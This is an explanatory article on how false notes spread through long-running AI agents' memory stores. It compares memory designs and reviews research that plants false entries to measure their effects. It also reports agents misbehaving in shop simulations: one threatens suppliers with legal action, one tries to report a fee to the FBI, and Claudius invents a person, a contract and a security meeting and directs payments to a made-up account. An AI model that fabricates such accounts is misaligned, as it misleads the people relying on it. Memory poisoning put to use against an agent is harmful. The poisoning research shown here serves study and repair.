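# How errors spread through the memory of long-running AI agents, compared by memory design

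## How agents store notes, and what can happen to a false one

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop. The model picks an action, such as sending an email or running code, and a program carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then picks the next action. On each pass, the model can read only a limited amount of text, called its context window, which is measured in tokens (roughly three-quarters of an English word each). An agent rarely fills the window when answering one question, but it will when working for days or weeks. Because the model retains nothing between calls, it can then no longer read the early part of the run.

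Du's (2026) survey, *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, gives the example of a debugging assistant with no memory, which re-reads the same documentation every Monday and retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday. Larger context windows only postpone this problem, because a long enough run outgrows any window. The cost of processing text also rises steeply with its length, and models use material in the middle of a long text less reliably than material near either end. Developers could instead train new facts into the model's weights, but as Du points out, facts held that way are hard to inspect and delete, so most deployed agents keep their memory outside the model, as text or code. Anyone can open such a store and find a false note in it, but the agent may also read that note and act on it.

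### The memory loop

Call one stored item an entry: a note, a fact, a line of a summary, a rule, a program. The agent acts and sees a result. The agent, or the software around it, writes an entry about what happened. Before the next action something retrieves a few entries and places them in the context window, and from time to time something updates the store by merging, rewriting or deleting. Du puts the loop into two lines, which look like this without their terms for goals and rewards:

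*a*ₜ = π(*x*ₜ, R(*M*ₜ, *x*ₜ))

*M*ₜ₊₁ = U(*M*ₜ, *x*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ)

At step *t*, the agent receives an input *x*. The retrieval function R selects the entries in memory *M* that seem relevant to *x*, and the model π produces an action *a* from the input and those entries. The environment returns an observation *o*, and the update function U produces the next version of the memory from the old version and the latest events.

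The difficulty arises because *M* appears on both sides of the second line. An error in today's memory can reach tomorrow's directly, because *U* carries old entries forward. It can also get there through *a*, when the agent acts on the wrong entry and the resulting observation is stored.

An agent has only partial observations of the world, so Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, give it a "belief state", a working picture of its situation. They treat updating the memory store and updating this picture as separate steps. An agent can therefore have a false entry in its store without including it in the picture it acts on.

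### The running example: order 14

Shops have become a common test bed for long-running agents. *AutoVend* (2026), itself a vending benchmark, lists others built around online stores, a supermarket and single vending machines. It explains that shops are used because a seller's decisions affect stock and cash long after the seller makes them. In the *Vending-Bench* simulation (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an agent emails suppliers, sets prices and instructs a second agent to stock the machine. The agent sees only the last 30,000 tokens of its history. For anything older, it has three memory stores that it can read, write to and delete from. A successor, Vending-Bench 2, extends the task to a simulated year.

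One ordinary mistake from that setting will serve throughout. A supplier's confirmation email names an expected arrival date, and the agent takes the goods as delivered once the date comes round, although they may turn up later. Suppose the email for order 14 names day 30. On the morning of day 30 the agent writes "order 14 has arrived". The goods come on day 31. (In the simulation the gap is a matter of hours; a full day is easier to follow.)

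The note is false on day 30 but true from day 31 onwards, so somebody auditing the store on day 40 would find nothing wrong with it except perhaps the date. But on day 30 the agent told its helper to load goods that weren't there, received an error message, and may well have written down a false explanation for the error, which would still be false on day 40.

### Seven designs

*Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) describes two ways that surveys classify agent memory. One, borrowed from psychology, sorts memory by what it holds (the present context, past events, facts or skills). The other sorts it by operation, since almost all modern systems form, manage and retrieve entries. This section groups designs by how text enters memory and how it is retrieved, because these matter more for tracing an error than what the text is about.

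A scratchpad is free text that the agent writes and edits for itself. The agent records order 14 in its own words as a line in the notes for day 30, and the line stays until the agent changes it.

A key-value store keeps each entry under a name, and writing to an existing name replaces the old value. Suppose the agent wrongly stores "arrived" under `order_14_status`. Writing the correct status to that name later replaces the error, but if the agent writes it to `order14` instead, the store keeps both answers.

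A vector store retrieves entries by meaning. Software converts each entry into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and returns the entries whose embeddings are closest to the query's. A query about what there is to restock would probably return the note on order 14. After day 31, it would probably also return the record of the real delivery, because the two sentences are almost alike.

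A memory stream is a time-ordered log. The software records everything the agent perceives in it, and the model occasionally adds higher-level conclusions, called reflections. *Generative Agents* (2023) used memory streams for the characters of a simulated town. In this design, the log stores the supplier's email as an observation and the false conclusion drawn from it, "order 14 has arrived", as a reflection, so it contains both the mistake and the evidence against it.

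*MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) describes paged memory, a design modelled on operating systems. The agent moves text between a small area that is always in view and larger stores outside it. The false note might be in the visible area while the misread email is in the message log. The agent could retrieve the email with one search, but only if something prompted it to search.

An agent with an always-visible knowledge base doesn't need to search its notes. The best-known example is Claude Plays Pokémon, a livestream in which a model from the AI company Anthropic played an old video game. In Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*, the lead developer, David Hershey, says he wanted to learn how the model handles very long tasks. According to the blog post *claude plays pokemon*, which reconstructs the first version of the set-up, every prompt contained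 the whole knowledge base. It had four named sections, including an inventory, which the agent could add to, edit or delete. A shop agent built this way would read the note that order 14 had arrived at each step it took, until an edit removed the line.

A skill library stores programs that the agent wrote and can run again. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes one for the game Minecraft that saves a program only after a success check. A skill library has no natural place for a sentence about one order, so the mistake would enter as an assumption in the code. For example, a restocking program might start work on the expected date without checking the storeroom. That program would pass a test on a day when the goods had come early.

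The table compares the designs on four properties. The last column covers the trajectory, which is the raw record of the agent's actions and what the environment returned. Without this record, nobody can trace an entry back to the event behind it.

| Design | Who decides what to write | What brings an entry back into view | Can old text change? | Does the raw trajectory survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
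| Scratchpad | The agent | The agent opens it | Yes, freely | Not in the scratchpad |
| Key-value store | The agent | The agent asks for the name | Yes, a new value replaces the old one | Not in the store |
| Vector store | The agent, or a program that extracts facts | Similarity to the current query | In some systems; others only add | Only if the entries are raw records |
| Memory stream | Software logs observations; the model adds reflections | A score for recency, importance and relevance | The basic design only adds | Yes, as a log of observations in words |
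| Paged memory | The agent, alongside an automatic message log | The visible area needs no retrieval; the agent searches the rest | Yes in the visible area; the message log stays as it was | Yes, in the message log |
| Always-visible knowledge base | The agent, with comments from a second model | Every prompt includes it | Yes, section by section | Not in the agent's view: a summary replaces old turns |
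| Skill library | The agent writes; a success check admits | Similarity between the task and a description of the program | Mostly before saving, while the agent debugs | No, only the program and a list of past tasks |

Real products don't fit neatly into these rows. Du calls mixtures of several stores the norm in production, and the vector-store row covers quite different systems. They range from append-only stores, which add new entries but never alter or remove old ones, to Mem0, which, as *ThinkFlow* (2026) describes it, extracts facts from a conversation and has a model choose whether to insert, modify, remove or ignore each one.

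The table's second column also uses "the agent" to cover several methods. Usually the model decides, calling a memory tool when its instructions and its own judgement suggest it. The system can instead follow fixed rules, such as summarising every so many turns. Du finds these rules predictable and easy to debug, but unable to take context into account. A few recent systems use reinforcement learning to train the model to manage its store, which costs more and makes it hard to explain afterwards why an entry was added or removed.

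### False, stale, and missing a condition

A false entry was already wrong when the agent wrote it, while a stale entry was right when written and has since become wrong. On the morning of day 30, when order 14 is still on its way, "order 14 has arrived" is a false entry. "Order 14 is still on its way" is correct that day but stale on day 31. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) damages agents' memories to test repairs. It creates a false entry by changing "the user prefers black running shoes" to "red", and a stale one by bringing back an old preference for economy flights after the user has moved to business class.

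Some notes are wrong because they have lost a condition. Suppose a supplier delivers the next day if the order is placed before noon, but the agent records only "delivers the next day". The note is misleading even if every word in it comes from the supplier's email. *MemSecBench* (2026) defines this failure as applying a rule after its valid entity, task, exception or other condition has been lost or become too general, and points out that the remembered statement may have been correct in its original scope.

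The distinction matters because no single check catches all these errors. Comparing an entry with its source exposes the false note on order 14, since the email contained a promised date but no report of delivery. It also exposes the missing noon deadline. It doesn't catch the stale entry, because that entry matched its source. A timestamp can show that a note is old, but not that it was wrong when it was written.

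*MemDoctor* (2026) sorts memory failures by stage into distortions, omissions, lost updates and retrieval errors. A distortion creates a false entry, and a lost update leaves a stale one. But an omission leaves no text to inspect, and a retrieval error can cause a wrong answer even when every entry in the store is correct.

### The fates of a false entry

What happens to a false entry next depends on the memory design and partly on luck. The agent may never read it, or may read it repeatedly. The agent may also write the error into other text, or make the same error again from later experience. A correction may replace the entry, or the store may lose it. Several of these can happen to the same note in turn.

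A false entry does no harm if the agent never reads it. Scratchpads can fill with pages that the agent doesn't reopen, and a vector store returns only the few entries nearest to the query. But an unread entry could still be retrieved at any point before the run ends, for example by a question about late deliveries in week nine. A knowledge base that is included in every prompt doesn't offer even this protection.

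Error propagation occurs when a stored error affects later behaviour because the agent retrieves and uses it. The simplest case is repeated reading of the same false note. On day 30 the agent reads that order 14 has arrived, orders a restock, gets an error message, reads the note again and looks for some other cause. The damage grows even though the note hasn't changed. Checking the storeroom can show whether order 14 has arrived, but Du describes a worse kind of entry, in which an agent concludes that a certain service always fails with a certain setting, never calls it that way again, and so never gathers the evidence that would overturn the conclusion.

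Rewriting a false note restates the error in new words. This can happen during compaction, where a shorter summary replaces the working history so that the run can continue, when the model writes a reflection, or during consolidation, which turns several stored experiences into a general rule or lesson. After the failed restock, the agent might write "order 14 arrived on day 30 but stocking failed; the stocking helper is unreliable". This adds a second error, the claim about the helper, which remains even if the original note is corrected. These errors can spread without an attacker. In the set-up of *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), the agent itself writes every false record after the first, based on what it has read in its own store, so a filter that looks for planted text won't catch those records.

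*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) uses the term "error reproduction" for a cycle in which a stored rule shapes what the agent does, the record of what it did goes into memory, and the model then infers the same faulty rule from that record. Deleting a rule doesn't revise the trajectories it influenced. Suppose an agent follows the rule "restock on the morning of the expected date" for orders 15 to 20, and somebody then deletes the rule. Six trajectories remain in which the agent restocked on the expected morning, and on four of those mornings the goods happened to be there. A model that reads these records for lessons may well write the rule again without ever having seen the deleted one.

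However, an error can recur without being reproduced from memory. An agent that misreads confirmation emails will announce order 15 too early whether or not it read its note on order 14. To show that memory caused the second error, someone has to compare the run with one in which the first note was absent.

Correcting a false entry can mean overwriting it, marking it as retired, or adding a newer entry that contradicts it, which is the only option in an append-only store. Correction works claim by claim and doesn't always last. *KEEPER* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is standing in a kitchen beside an empty metal pot, while its written memory records that it is in the bathroom and that the pot contains an unknown substance. One update corrects the location but keeps the substance, although the same observation contradicts both claims. The recorded location later becomes wrong again.

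An agent can forget a false note without correcting it, and the two are easy to confuse. In the same case, the claim about the pot remains through several updates, becomes vague, and then disappears, but the memory never records that the pot is empty. The same could happen to the note about order 14. If it drops out of a summary on the evening of day 30 and nothing replaces it, an agent that rereads the supplier's email that night can make the same inference and write the note again.

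## Planting a false entry and following it

The false note about order 14 appears to have caused the failed restock on day 30. But the log would look the same if the agent had ignored the note and misread the supplier's email again.

Researchers often study agent failures by having a person or a model read the transcripts of failed runs and assign each a cause. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) object that these labels can't separate a cause from something that merely happened alongside the failure. In one such list of failure types, lapses in verification were also common in runs that succeeded. Pakhomov and Nijkamp call instead for stopping the run at a saved point, changing one thing in the history the agent sees, and letting it continue. For memory, that means planting a false entry.

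### The procedure

1. Choose a question or task that the agent gets right with its memory intact.
2. Make one entry wrong and check that the edit works. For order 14, "expected on day 30" becomes "arrived on day 30", and an agent that sees only this entry should answer that the goods are in the storeroom.
3. Make a control: a second copy of the memory with an edit in the same place that changes no fact, such as putting the sentences in another order.
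4. Continue the run from both copies. Record whether the error is still in the store, whether the agent retrieved the entry, whether it cited the entry, and whether it gave a wrong answer or took a wrong action.
5. Subtract the control's failures from the failures that followed the planted error.

The control matters because a model's output is partly random, and even a harmless change to its input can alter everything it writes afterwards. A comparison with the untouched run would count those accidents as damage done by the false entry. *MemDoctor* expresses the subtraction as an excess failure rate:

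*P* = (1/*N*) Σ [*c*(control) − *c*(planted)]

Here *N* is the number of questions the agent answered correctly before any edit, and *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If 45 of 100 answers are wrong after the planted error and 2 are wrong after the harmless edit, *P* is 0.43, or 43 percentage points.

A run restarted from a saved point can differ from the original even when nothing has been edited. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, and restarted each one with a fixed script in place of a model. Five restarted copies of each state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshot had left out the position of the random-number generator, and restoring it removed every difference.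 The final scores never changed, so checking only the scores would have missed the problem. Whether such differences change a model's behavior is still unmeasured, but comparing an unedited restart with the original run would at least reveal them. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a related safeguard in the ReplayRCA method, which compares each changed action with a retry of the original action after restoration.

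### A count at each stage

*MemDoctor* applied this procedure to an assistant that remembers long conversations containing text and images. The assistant writes each turn into a record, merges the record into a similar one if they describe the same thing, and retrieves records by embedding. Its memory is therefore a vector store that rewrites its entries. The study planted errors in 20 conversations and carried each damaged memory through every later merge.

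A distortion replaced a fact with a plausible wrong value, and an omission removed the fact. The edited record had to read like an ordinary one, and other questions about the same turns had to remain answerable. The table shows approximate numbers of cases, calculated from the published percentages.

| What happened | Distortion (133 planted) | Omission (130 planted) |
|---|---|---|
| Error still in the affected records at the end | 106 | 85 |
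| Agent retrieved an affected record | 133 | 110 |
| Wrong answer | 60 | 37 |
| Wrong answer that cited an affected record | 58 | 23 |
| Wrong answer after the harmless edit | 3 | 4 |
| Excess wrong answers | 57 | 33 |

In about 27 of the 133 distortion cases, the wrong value was gone by the end, because merging records changes them and can restore the correct fact. Retrieval returned an affected record every time, but the assistant still answered more than half of the questions correctly.

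The effect of an edit depended largely on what else was in the store. In 75 of the distortion cases, no other record or image could supply the answer. About 53 of those answers were wrong, against 2 after the harmless edit, a rise of 68 percentage points. In the other 58 cases, another record or image still held the fact, and about 7 answers were wrong against 1, a rise of 10 points. Omissions followed the same pattern, with rises of 59 and 5 points. The split probably exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because the team sorted cases by whether the assistant still answered correctly straight after the edit. A case where it resisted the error for an unrelated reason would also count as having another source.

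This bears on the choice of memory design, although the experiment did not compare designs. A key-value store that holds each fact once contains nothing to contradict a false value. A memory stream that also holds the supplier's email gives the agent a chance of retrieving the evidence against it. But extra copies help only if they are right. The team planted one error at a time, whereas an agent that has wrongly written "arrived" in three places has three records that agree on the error.

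Of the 60 wrong answers after a distortion, 58 quoted an affected record, so most would look well supported to anyone who audits answers by checking their sources. When the model that had built the memory reviewed its answers without being told which had failed, it found nothing wrong in two thirds of the distortion cases. In an earlier trial on 215 failures, the team told a model that the answer was wrong and let it read the whole memory log at once. The model attributed the failure to the answering step 74% of the time, and the repairs it chose worked about as often as answering again with more careful reasoning (32% against 31%).

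The team also tampered with retrieval while leaving the memory correct. When they pushed the needed records below the retrieval cutoff, the assistant answered wrongly in 45% of 289 cases, though this test had no control for comparison. In another 320 cases, they left the needed records in view and moved two similar-looking but unhelpful records to the top. The assistant got 8% of these wrong, about 26 answers. It also got 8% wrong when they moved two dissimilar records to the top instead, so the test showed no added harm from similarity.

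The same model, Qwen3-VL-30B, ran the memory, wrote the planted errors and graded the answers, so the same blind spots could affect all three steps. The errors specific to images and to merging had only 11 or 12 cases each, too few for reliable figures.

### Whether the agent acts on what it retrieves

An agent can retrieve an entry without using it, so a retrieval log doesn't show which entries affected its behavior. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tampered with the past experience that several agent systems feed back to their models. Damaging the stored trajectories usually hurt performance badly. Damaging the condensed lessons drawn from them mostly made little difference, even when the researchers replaced the text with meaningless symbols. In one system that stores only lessons, removing them lowered success on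 web tasks, but replacing them with irrelevant text had almost no effect.

Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026), in *The Compliance Trap*, directly measured how agents that operate websites use memory. They started each task twice from the same state, once without a memory and once with a short, plausible but wrong piece of advice. They added a third run with a memory from a different task on the same website, to test whether extra text alone did harm. Across five models, 63% to 72% of first actions followed the wrong advice, as judged by a model that compared the paired actions. In the two models with reported recovery rates, only 7–15% of the runs diverted by wrong advice returned to the path of the paired run without a memory, compared with 27–42% of the runs diverted by helpful advice.

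Following the wrong advice lowered success most for the stronger models. On the tasks where Qwen3.5-27B followed it, the model's success rate was 49.0% without the memory and 23.5% with it. For the three models with the lowest initial success rates, the drop was too small to distinguish from chance. The unrelated memory changed success rates by no more than 3 points. These 77 tasks overstate the typical effect because the researchers had selected tasks whose outcome was sensitive to memory. They therefore built 231 new tasks, each with a tempting wrong route, and wrong advice lowered success on these by 9.5 to 26 points. This test doesn't measure how often agents meet such routes in ordinary work.

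The two studies seem to disagree about whether agents heed short pieces of stored text, probably largely because the content differed. Zhao and colleagues found many condensed lessons too vague to guide a decision, whereas the wrong advice in the website tasks referred to real buttons and was something agents could follow at once. "Order 14 has arrived" is also short, but it is specific enough for an agent to act on immediately.

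### Memory updates and the conversation that follows

Suppose a false note leads the shop agent to tell the owner that order 14 has arrived, and somebody then deletes the note. The owner may still ask how much of order 14 has sold, which brings the error back. *When Errors Become Memories* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates this route, through the user, from the route through memory.

They built 144 simulated conversations of 15 turns. At turn 3 they prepared two versions of the assistant's reply, one right and one wrong, that differed only in the target fact. They could then give one version to the program that updates the memory and the other to the model that plays the user and writes the next question. This produces four runs for each conversation. Write *Y* for how often the error appears at some later turn, with the first letter below it showing what the memory received and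 the second what the user received (*c* for correct, *e* for error):

memory part = *Y*ₑ꜀ − *Y*꜀꜀

question part = *Y*꜀ₑ − *Y*꜀꜀

total = *Y*ₑₑ − *Y*꜀꜀

The interaction between the two routes is the total minus both parts. It was mostly negative or close to zero, which suggests that once the error has entered by one route, the other adds little.

How long the error seemed to last depended on how the researchers looked for it. One turn after planting, it appeared in the two tested models' ordinary replies 58 and 64 points more often than in the clean runs. Eleven turns later, the gaps were 4 and 7 points. Asking directly about the fact produced larger initial gaps of 94 and 77 points, and this effect lasted longer than the one in ordinary replies. Checking only ordinary replies would therefore have led someone to conclude too early that the error was gone. Memory accounted for the larger part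 of the effect when the researchers inspected the store, asked directly, or measured which answer the model assigned a higher probability.

How long the error stayed in memory depended on the memory design. The error gradually dropped out when the agent rewrote its whole memory after each turn, but it stayed at a high level for the rest of the conversation when the agent kept each turn as a separate entry and retrieved the three best matches. This comparison covers only what the memory held, and an agent may not use an error it has stored.

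For the repair test, Xiao and colleagues used the rewriting design and intervened shortly after planting the error. With no repair, a direct question brought out the error 17.8 points more often than in the clean run, averaged over the turns that followed. Restoring only the conversation cut this gap to 12.9 points (a 27.5% reduction), restoring only the memory cut it to 5.3 points (70.2%), and restoring both cut it to 0.3 points (98.3%). The researchers knew what the error was and when it had entered, so these figures are closer to a ceiling than to what a working agent could achieve by correcting itself.

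Fifteen turns is also very short compared with a run lasting days, and both answering models were small, with about 7 billion parameters. The analysis kept only conversations in which the wrong reply got into memory and the right one left it clean (125 for one model, 120 for the other), so it doesn't measure how often the error would have stayed out of memory. A model graded the results, and a second model regraded all 35,280 judgements. The second agreed with the first on 91.9% and found fewer errors overall, but the memory route was still stronger. The ranking of the routes is therefore more reliable than the exact sizes of their effects.

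### Errors that nobody planted

Planting a false entry shows what an error does once it exists, but not how often agents make one. To study failures that occur without planting, *MemDoctor* replaced the output of one stage at a time with a correct version and checked whether the answer became correct. This traced 394 of a smaller model's 467 failures. Of those, 38% came from answering, 34% from retrieval, 18% from writing and 10% from updating. So about 28% of the traced failures in this system began with a bad or damaged record.

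Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *MemTrace*, trace errors without such replacements. They add code to a memory system to record which operation read, produced or changed each piece of text, and join these records into a graph. They then search the graph for the earliest faulty operation whose correction would have rescued the answer, assuming everything after it had worked properly. Three people judged this for each of 160 natural failures, drawn equally from four memory systems. The researchers didn't rerun the systems to check, because changing an early memory could mean repeating hundreds of later interactions, and a later step might fail on its own anyway. The labels are therefore careful opinions about causes, and would still need an experiment to meet Pakhomov and Nijkamp's standard.

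Against those labels, GPT-5.4 found the right operation in 18.75% of cases when it read the log as one long text, 38.13% when it followed the graph, and 46.25% when it searched the recorded operations. Using the graph instead of the plain log helped most with Mem0, which extracts facts and then edits them, raising the share from 5% to 59%. GPT-5.4 favoured faults near the end of a run when it read the plain log, but Mem0's faults often came earlier. For instance, some Mem0 updates changed a memory's date but not its content, which would be enough to make a correct record of order 14 false.

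A trace like this identifies a possible cause of an error, which a developer can then test. *DoVer* (2025) treats each diagnosis from a log as a hypothesis, edits the suspected step, runs the system again and checks whether the outcome improves. Even untested diagnoses can be useful. Deng and colleagues used their traces to decide which of Mem0's instructions an automatic optimiser should rewrite. After this optimisation, Mem0's model-graded score on a set of long conversations rose from 59.08% to 66.70%. Without the traces, optimisation lowered the score to 44.73%.

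## Scratchpads and key-value stores the agent must choose to open

An agent with a scratchpad or a key-value store can read its notes only by requesting them. To do this, the model produces a tool call, which is structured text such as a request for the value stored under `order_14_status`. The software around the model looks up the entry and places it in the context window. The model can use the entry until newer text displaces it from the window, and then the agent has to request it again.

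Writing works the same way, but the call that stores a note also leaves the note's text in the visible history. If the agent stores the false note "order 14 has arrived", it rereads those words at every step without opening anything, until that part of the history leaves the context window. After that, it sees the note only if it chooses to open it.

From then on, neither the false entry nor a correction to it has any effect unless the agent opens it. The agent has to decide whether to look before it knows what is there. Once the original write has left the agent's context, the memory tool's description may be the only sign that notes exist. Letta, a company that makes memory software for agents, finds that weaker models tend to answer from whatever is already in context, while stronger ones infer that there is more to fetch. If so, stronger models benefit more from good notes and are harmed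 more by false ones. An agent may also open a note and not follow it. In one of Letta's runs, Claude Sonnet 5 mistook a standing instruction in its own memory for a planted attack and deleted it.

### One key or two

Suppose the agent finds the storeroom empty on the evening of day 30 and changes `order_14_status` from "arrived" to "not here yet". It can do this without reading the old value first, and later reads can't recover that value.

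To replace the error, though, the agent has to come up with the same name, and the original write may be out of view by evening. If it picks `order14` instead, a later read returns only the value under the name the agent asks for and doesn't show that the other exists. When the goods arrive on day 31, the original error becomes true and the correction becomes stale, so an agent that trusts the newer entry is now wrong. In a scratchpad, the two lines would at least be on the same page, where the agent might notice that they disagree.

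A developer can remove most of this risk by generating the names from order numbers or by showing the agent the existing names before each write. Neither method stops the agent from overwriting a correct value with a wrong one.

*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026), a simulation of an online shop, gives one of its two agents a single memory document. Every write replaces the whole document, so the agent can't create a second key. But it can lose true notes by failing to copy them across, and a false line persists for as long as the agent keeps copying it unchanged.

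The way the store works creates a risk that agents will invent a second key. How often they do is unknown, and none of the shop simulations in this section measures it.

### Vending-Bench: three stores and little reading

Backlund and Petersson published Vending-Bench in February 2025. Newer models have long since replaced the ones they tested, but the paper still contains the best-documented case of an agent that keeps notes and doesn't read them. The agent had a 30,000-token context window, plus a scratchpad, a key-value store and a vector store with no size limits. It started with $500, paid $2 a day to operate its vending machine, and had up to 2,000 messages in which to make money. They planned five runs per model.

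Results varied widely between runs of the same model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for a person who played once for five hours, but it sold nothing in its worst run.

Many failures began with the mistake behind order 14. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem. Instead, one Sonnet agent declared the business closed, and when the daily fee kept coming out of its account, it tried to report the charge to the FBI. An o3-mini agent made the same mistake and later began writing its tool calls as ordinary text, which left it unable to act for about 1,300 messages. Claude 3.5 Haiku made the opposite mistake. It checked the inventory once, correctly saw that the goods had not come, and kept threatening the supplier with legal action long after the goods had arrived.

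Backlund and Petersson found these beliefs in the agents' messages and actions, and don't report finding them in any of the three stores. The Sonnet agent that wrote to the FBI probably didn't need a stored note to persist in its error. Sonnet took 51 simulated days on average to fill its context window, and this run lasted about 18, so the supplier's email was probably still in the window. In another run, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up on the business and recovered more than 800 messages later. It corrected itself after rereading an email in its inbox, not a stored note, and noticing that the email was dated after its failed attempt to restock.

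Sonnet wrote a long summary to the scratchpad each day, covering what had sold, what was in stock and whether the day had been good or bad, but never retrieved any of it. Backlund and Petersson suggest that the writing may have helped anyway, much as working through a problem on paper does. If so, a false note could also mislead the agent without being retrieved, while it was still in the visible history. The human player used the scratchpad more sparingly, for suppliers' email addresses and account numbers. Haiku also relied on the scratchpad but sold almost nothing, so heavy note-taking did not guarantee success.

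Backlund and Petersson tested GPT-4o mini with context windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens. The share of tool calls that went to memory did not differ significantly, though agents with smaller windows saw less of their history and may have had more need of their notes. The agents with larger windows earned less. The test covered one small model with five runs per setting, so it is weak evidence about window size in general.

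They also asked whether agents fail because the window fills and early events drop out of view. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the window filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.167, but leaving out Gemini 2.0 Pro raises it to about 0.81 (calculated from the published averages). That model's average and worst scores are identical, which suggests they came from a single run. Even the higher figure wouldn't show that a full window causes failure, because an agent that gets through more days per message will tend to reach both points later.

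On average, Haiku stopped selling 24 days before its window filled, so forgetting can't explain its typical failure. Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its window filled, so an agent could run the machine for weeks without seeing its early history. This doesn't show that the notes made that possible, since Sonnet never retrieved its daily summaries.

Every agent in Vending-Bench had all three stores, and no experiment took one away. The results therefore can't show whether a key-value store limits the spread of errors better than a scratchpad, or whether having notes helped at all.

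### Newer simulations

According to Epoch AI, the year-long Vending-Bench 2 adds dishonest suppliers, refund demands, and late or failed deliveries. Failed deliveries make the order 14 mistake more serious, since waiting no longer guarantees that the note will become true. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary of the benchmark, also lists new tools for notes and reminders. Reminders partly solve the problem of unread notes, because they give the agent a reason to look. But the benchmark reports only the final bank balance, which can't show whether the agent opened its notes.

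In *EcoGym*, Hu, Xia and colleagues (2026) compared memory set-ups in an open adaptation of the original vending simulation. They ran two Gemini models, first with only the latest 128 steps in view and then with one of four memory systems added. Three were standard types that they call working, symbolic and episodic memory, and the fourth was the commercial system Mem0. The table gives the final net worth.

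| Model | No added memory | Working | Symbolic | Episodic | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 5,676 | 10,099 | 9,661 | 8,127 | 7,360 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 11,282 | 13,679 | 15,567 | 18,939 | 15,406 |

Every system beat having no added memory, but the rankings almost reversed between Flash and Pro. Working memory was the best of the four for Flash and the worst for Pro, and in a second simulation, about freelance work, Pro did worse with it than with no added memory. Some of the gaps are also too small to matter. Pro's net worth without added memory had a standard deviation of about 1,000 between runs, far more than the difference between its symbolic and Mem0 scores. The table also measures only money, and a memory system could raise profits while storing more false entries if the true ones were useful enough.

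*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives clearer evidence of how often current agents use an optional store. It tested 18 models on running online shops for a simulated year. When an agent's history reached 120,000 tokens, the software removed the oldest part, usually about half. Agents were told about this policy in advance and could keep up to 20 titled notes that would survive the removals. An agent had to ask to read its notes, and the text it read could later be removed like the rest of its history. The software removed old history 1,495 times in 90 runs, or roughly 17 times a run.

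Even so, only 2.1% of all tool calls went to the notes. Claude Opus 4.8 used the largest share of its calls on them, 4.7%, or about 70 calls in a simulated year. Qwen3.5-Plus never wrote a note in any of its five runs and went bankrupt in four. The lack of notes may not explain those bankruptcies, because GPT-5.5 made more memory calls than any other model (about 135 a year) and still went bankrupt in two of its five runs.

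The shops show what an agent might lose by not keeping or consulting notes. When an agent reorders an item from the same supplier, it could ask for the best price it has had before. For 16 of the 18 models, prices on repeat orders were worse than if the agent's own past prices had come in random order. Fan and colleagues offer three possible reasons, which their data can't separate: the old prices had left the context window, the agents hardly used their notes, and the models weren't retrained during the year. The agents also went back to suppliers that had cheated them, but a note might not have prevented this, since no message named the supplier behind a bad batch.

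### Two ways to show an agent its notes

MerchantBench comes closer to comparing memory that the agent must open with memory that is always in view. Shi and colleagues ran eight models with two kinds of agent, three times each, for 365 simulated days per run. The simpler agent, ReAct, must call a tool to read its single memory document. When its history reaches 160,000 tokens, it gets a reminder to save anything important, and the software then cuts the history to the latest 30,000 tokens. The other agent, Hermes, has its stored memory inserted into every turn, much like the knowledge bases of the Pokémon-playing agents.

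On average, the models finished with 53.3% more in net assets with Hermes than with ReAct. Seven of the eight did better with Hermes, while Kimi K2.6 earned slightly less. Qwen3.7-Max gained the most (187.8%), and Claude Opus 4.8 had the smallest gain of the seven (11.5%). This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory, because Hermes also summarises its history, can run code, and can save procedures for later use.

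Shi and colleagues trace two lasting false beliefs through memory, both from Hermes. A Claude Opus 4.8 agent concluded that removing weak products would concentrate customers on the rest. Its range shrank from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322. But each product had its own demand, and the agent's instructions stated that empty shelf slots reduce exposure. A Qwen3.7-Max agent decided on day 282 that the year would end on day 285, and stopped filling empty slots although 83 days remained. It dropped the idea only after day 285 had passed, even though its instructions stated that the year had 365 days.

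Two examples can't establish that errors persist more often in Hermes's always-visible memory than in notes a ReAct agent must choose to open. The always-visible memory may have kept these errors alive, since a ReAct agent could have left the same note unopened, but that agent could just as easily have missed a correction.

Hermes's instructions tell the model not to store anything that will be out of date within a week. This is a sensible filter that should keep "order 14 has arrived" out of memory, but it wouldn't have caught the product-range error, because a claim about how customers behave sounds permanent. If such a claim is false, it can misdirect the shop for the rest of the year.

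### Project Vend: a false meeting in the notes

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack. It had tools for keeping notes, such as balances and expected cash flow.

On March 31, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with Sarah, a nonexistent Andon Labs employee. It also claimed to have signed a contract in person at the Simpsons' home address. The next morning it promised to wear a blue blazer and a red tie while delivering products. When staff objected that it was a language model, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Then it realised that the date was April 1. Its internal notes described a meeting with security that never took place, at which it had supposedly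 learned that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke.

The meeting is the only one of these inventions that Anthropic says was in the notes. Sarah and the contract signing appear in Claudius's exchanges with staff. Earlier, Claudius had for a time told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. That error could well have persisted because of a stored note, though the model may instead have been rereading its own recent messages, and Anthropic doesn't say which.

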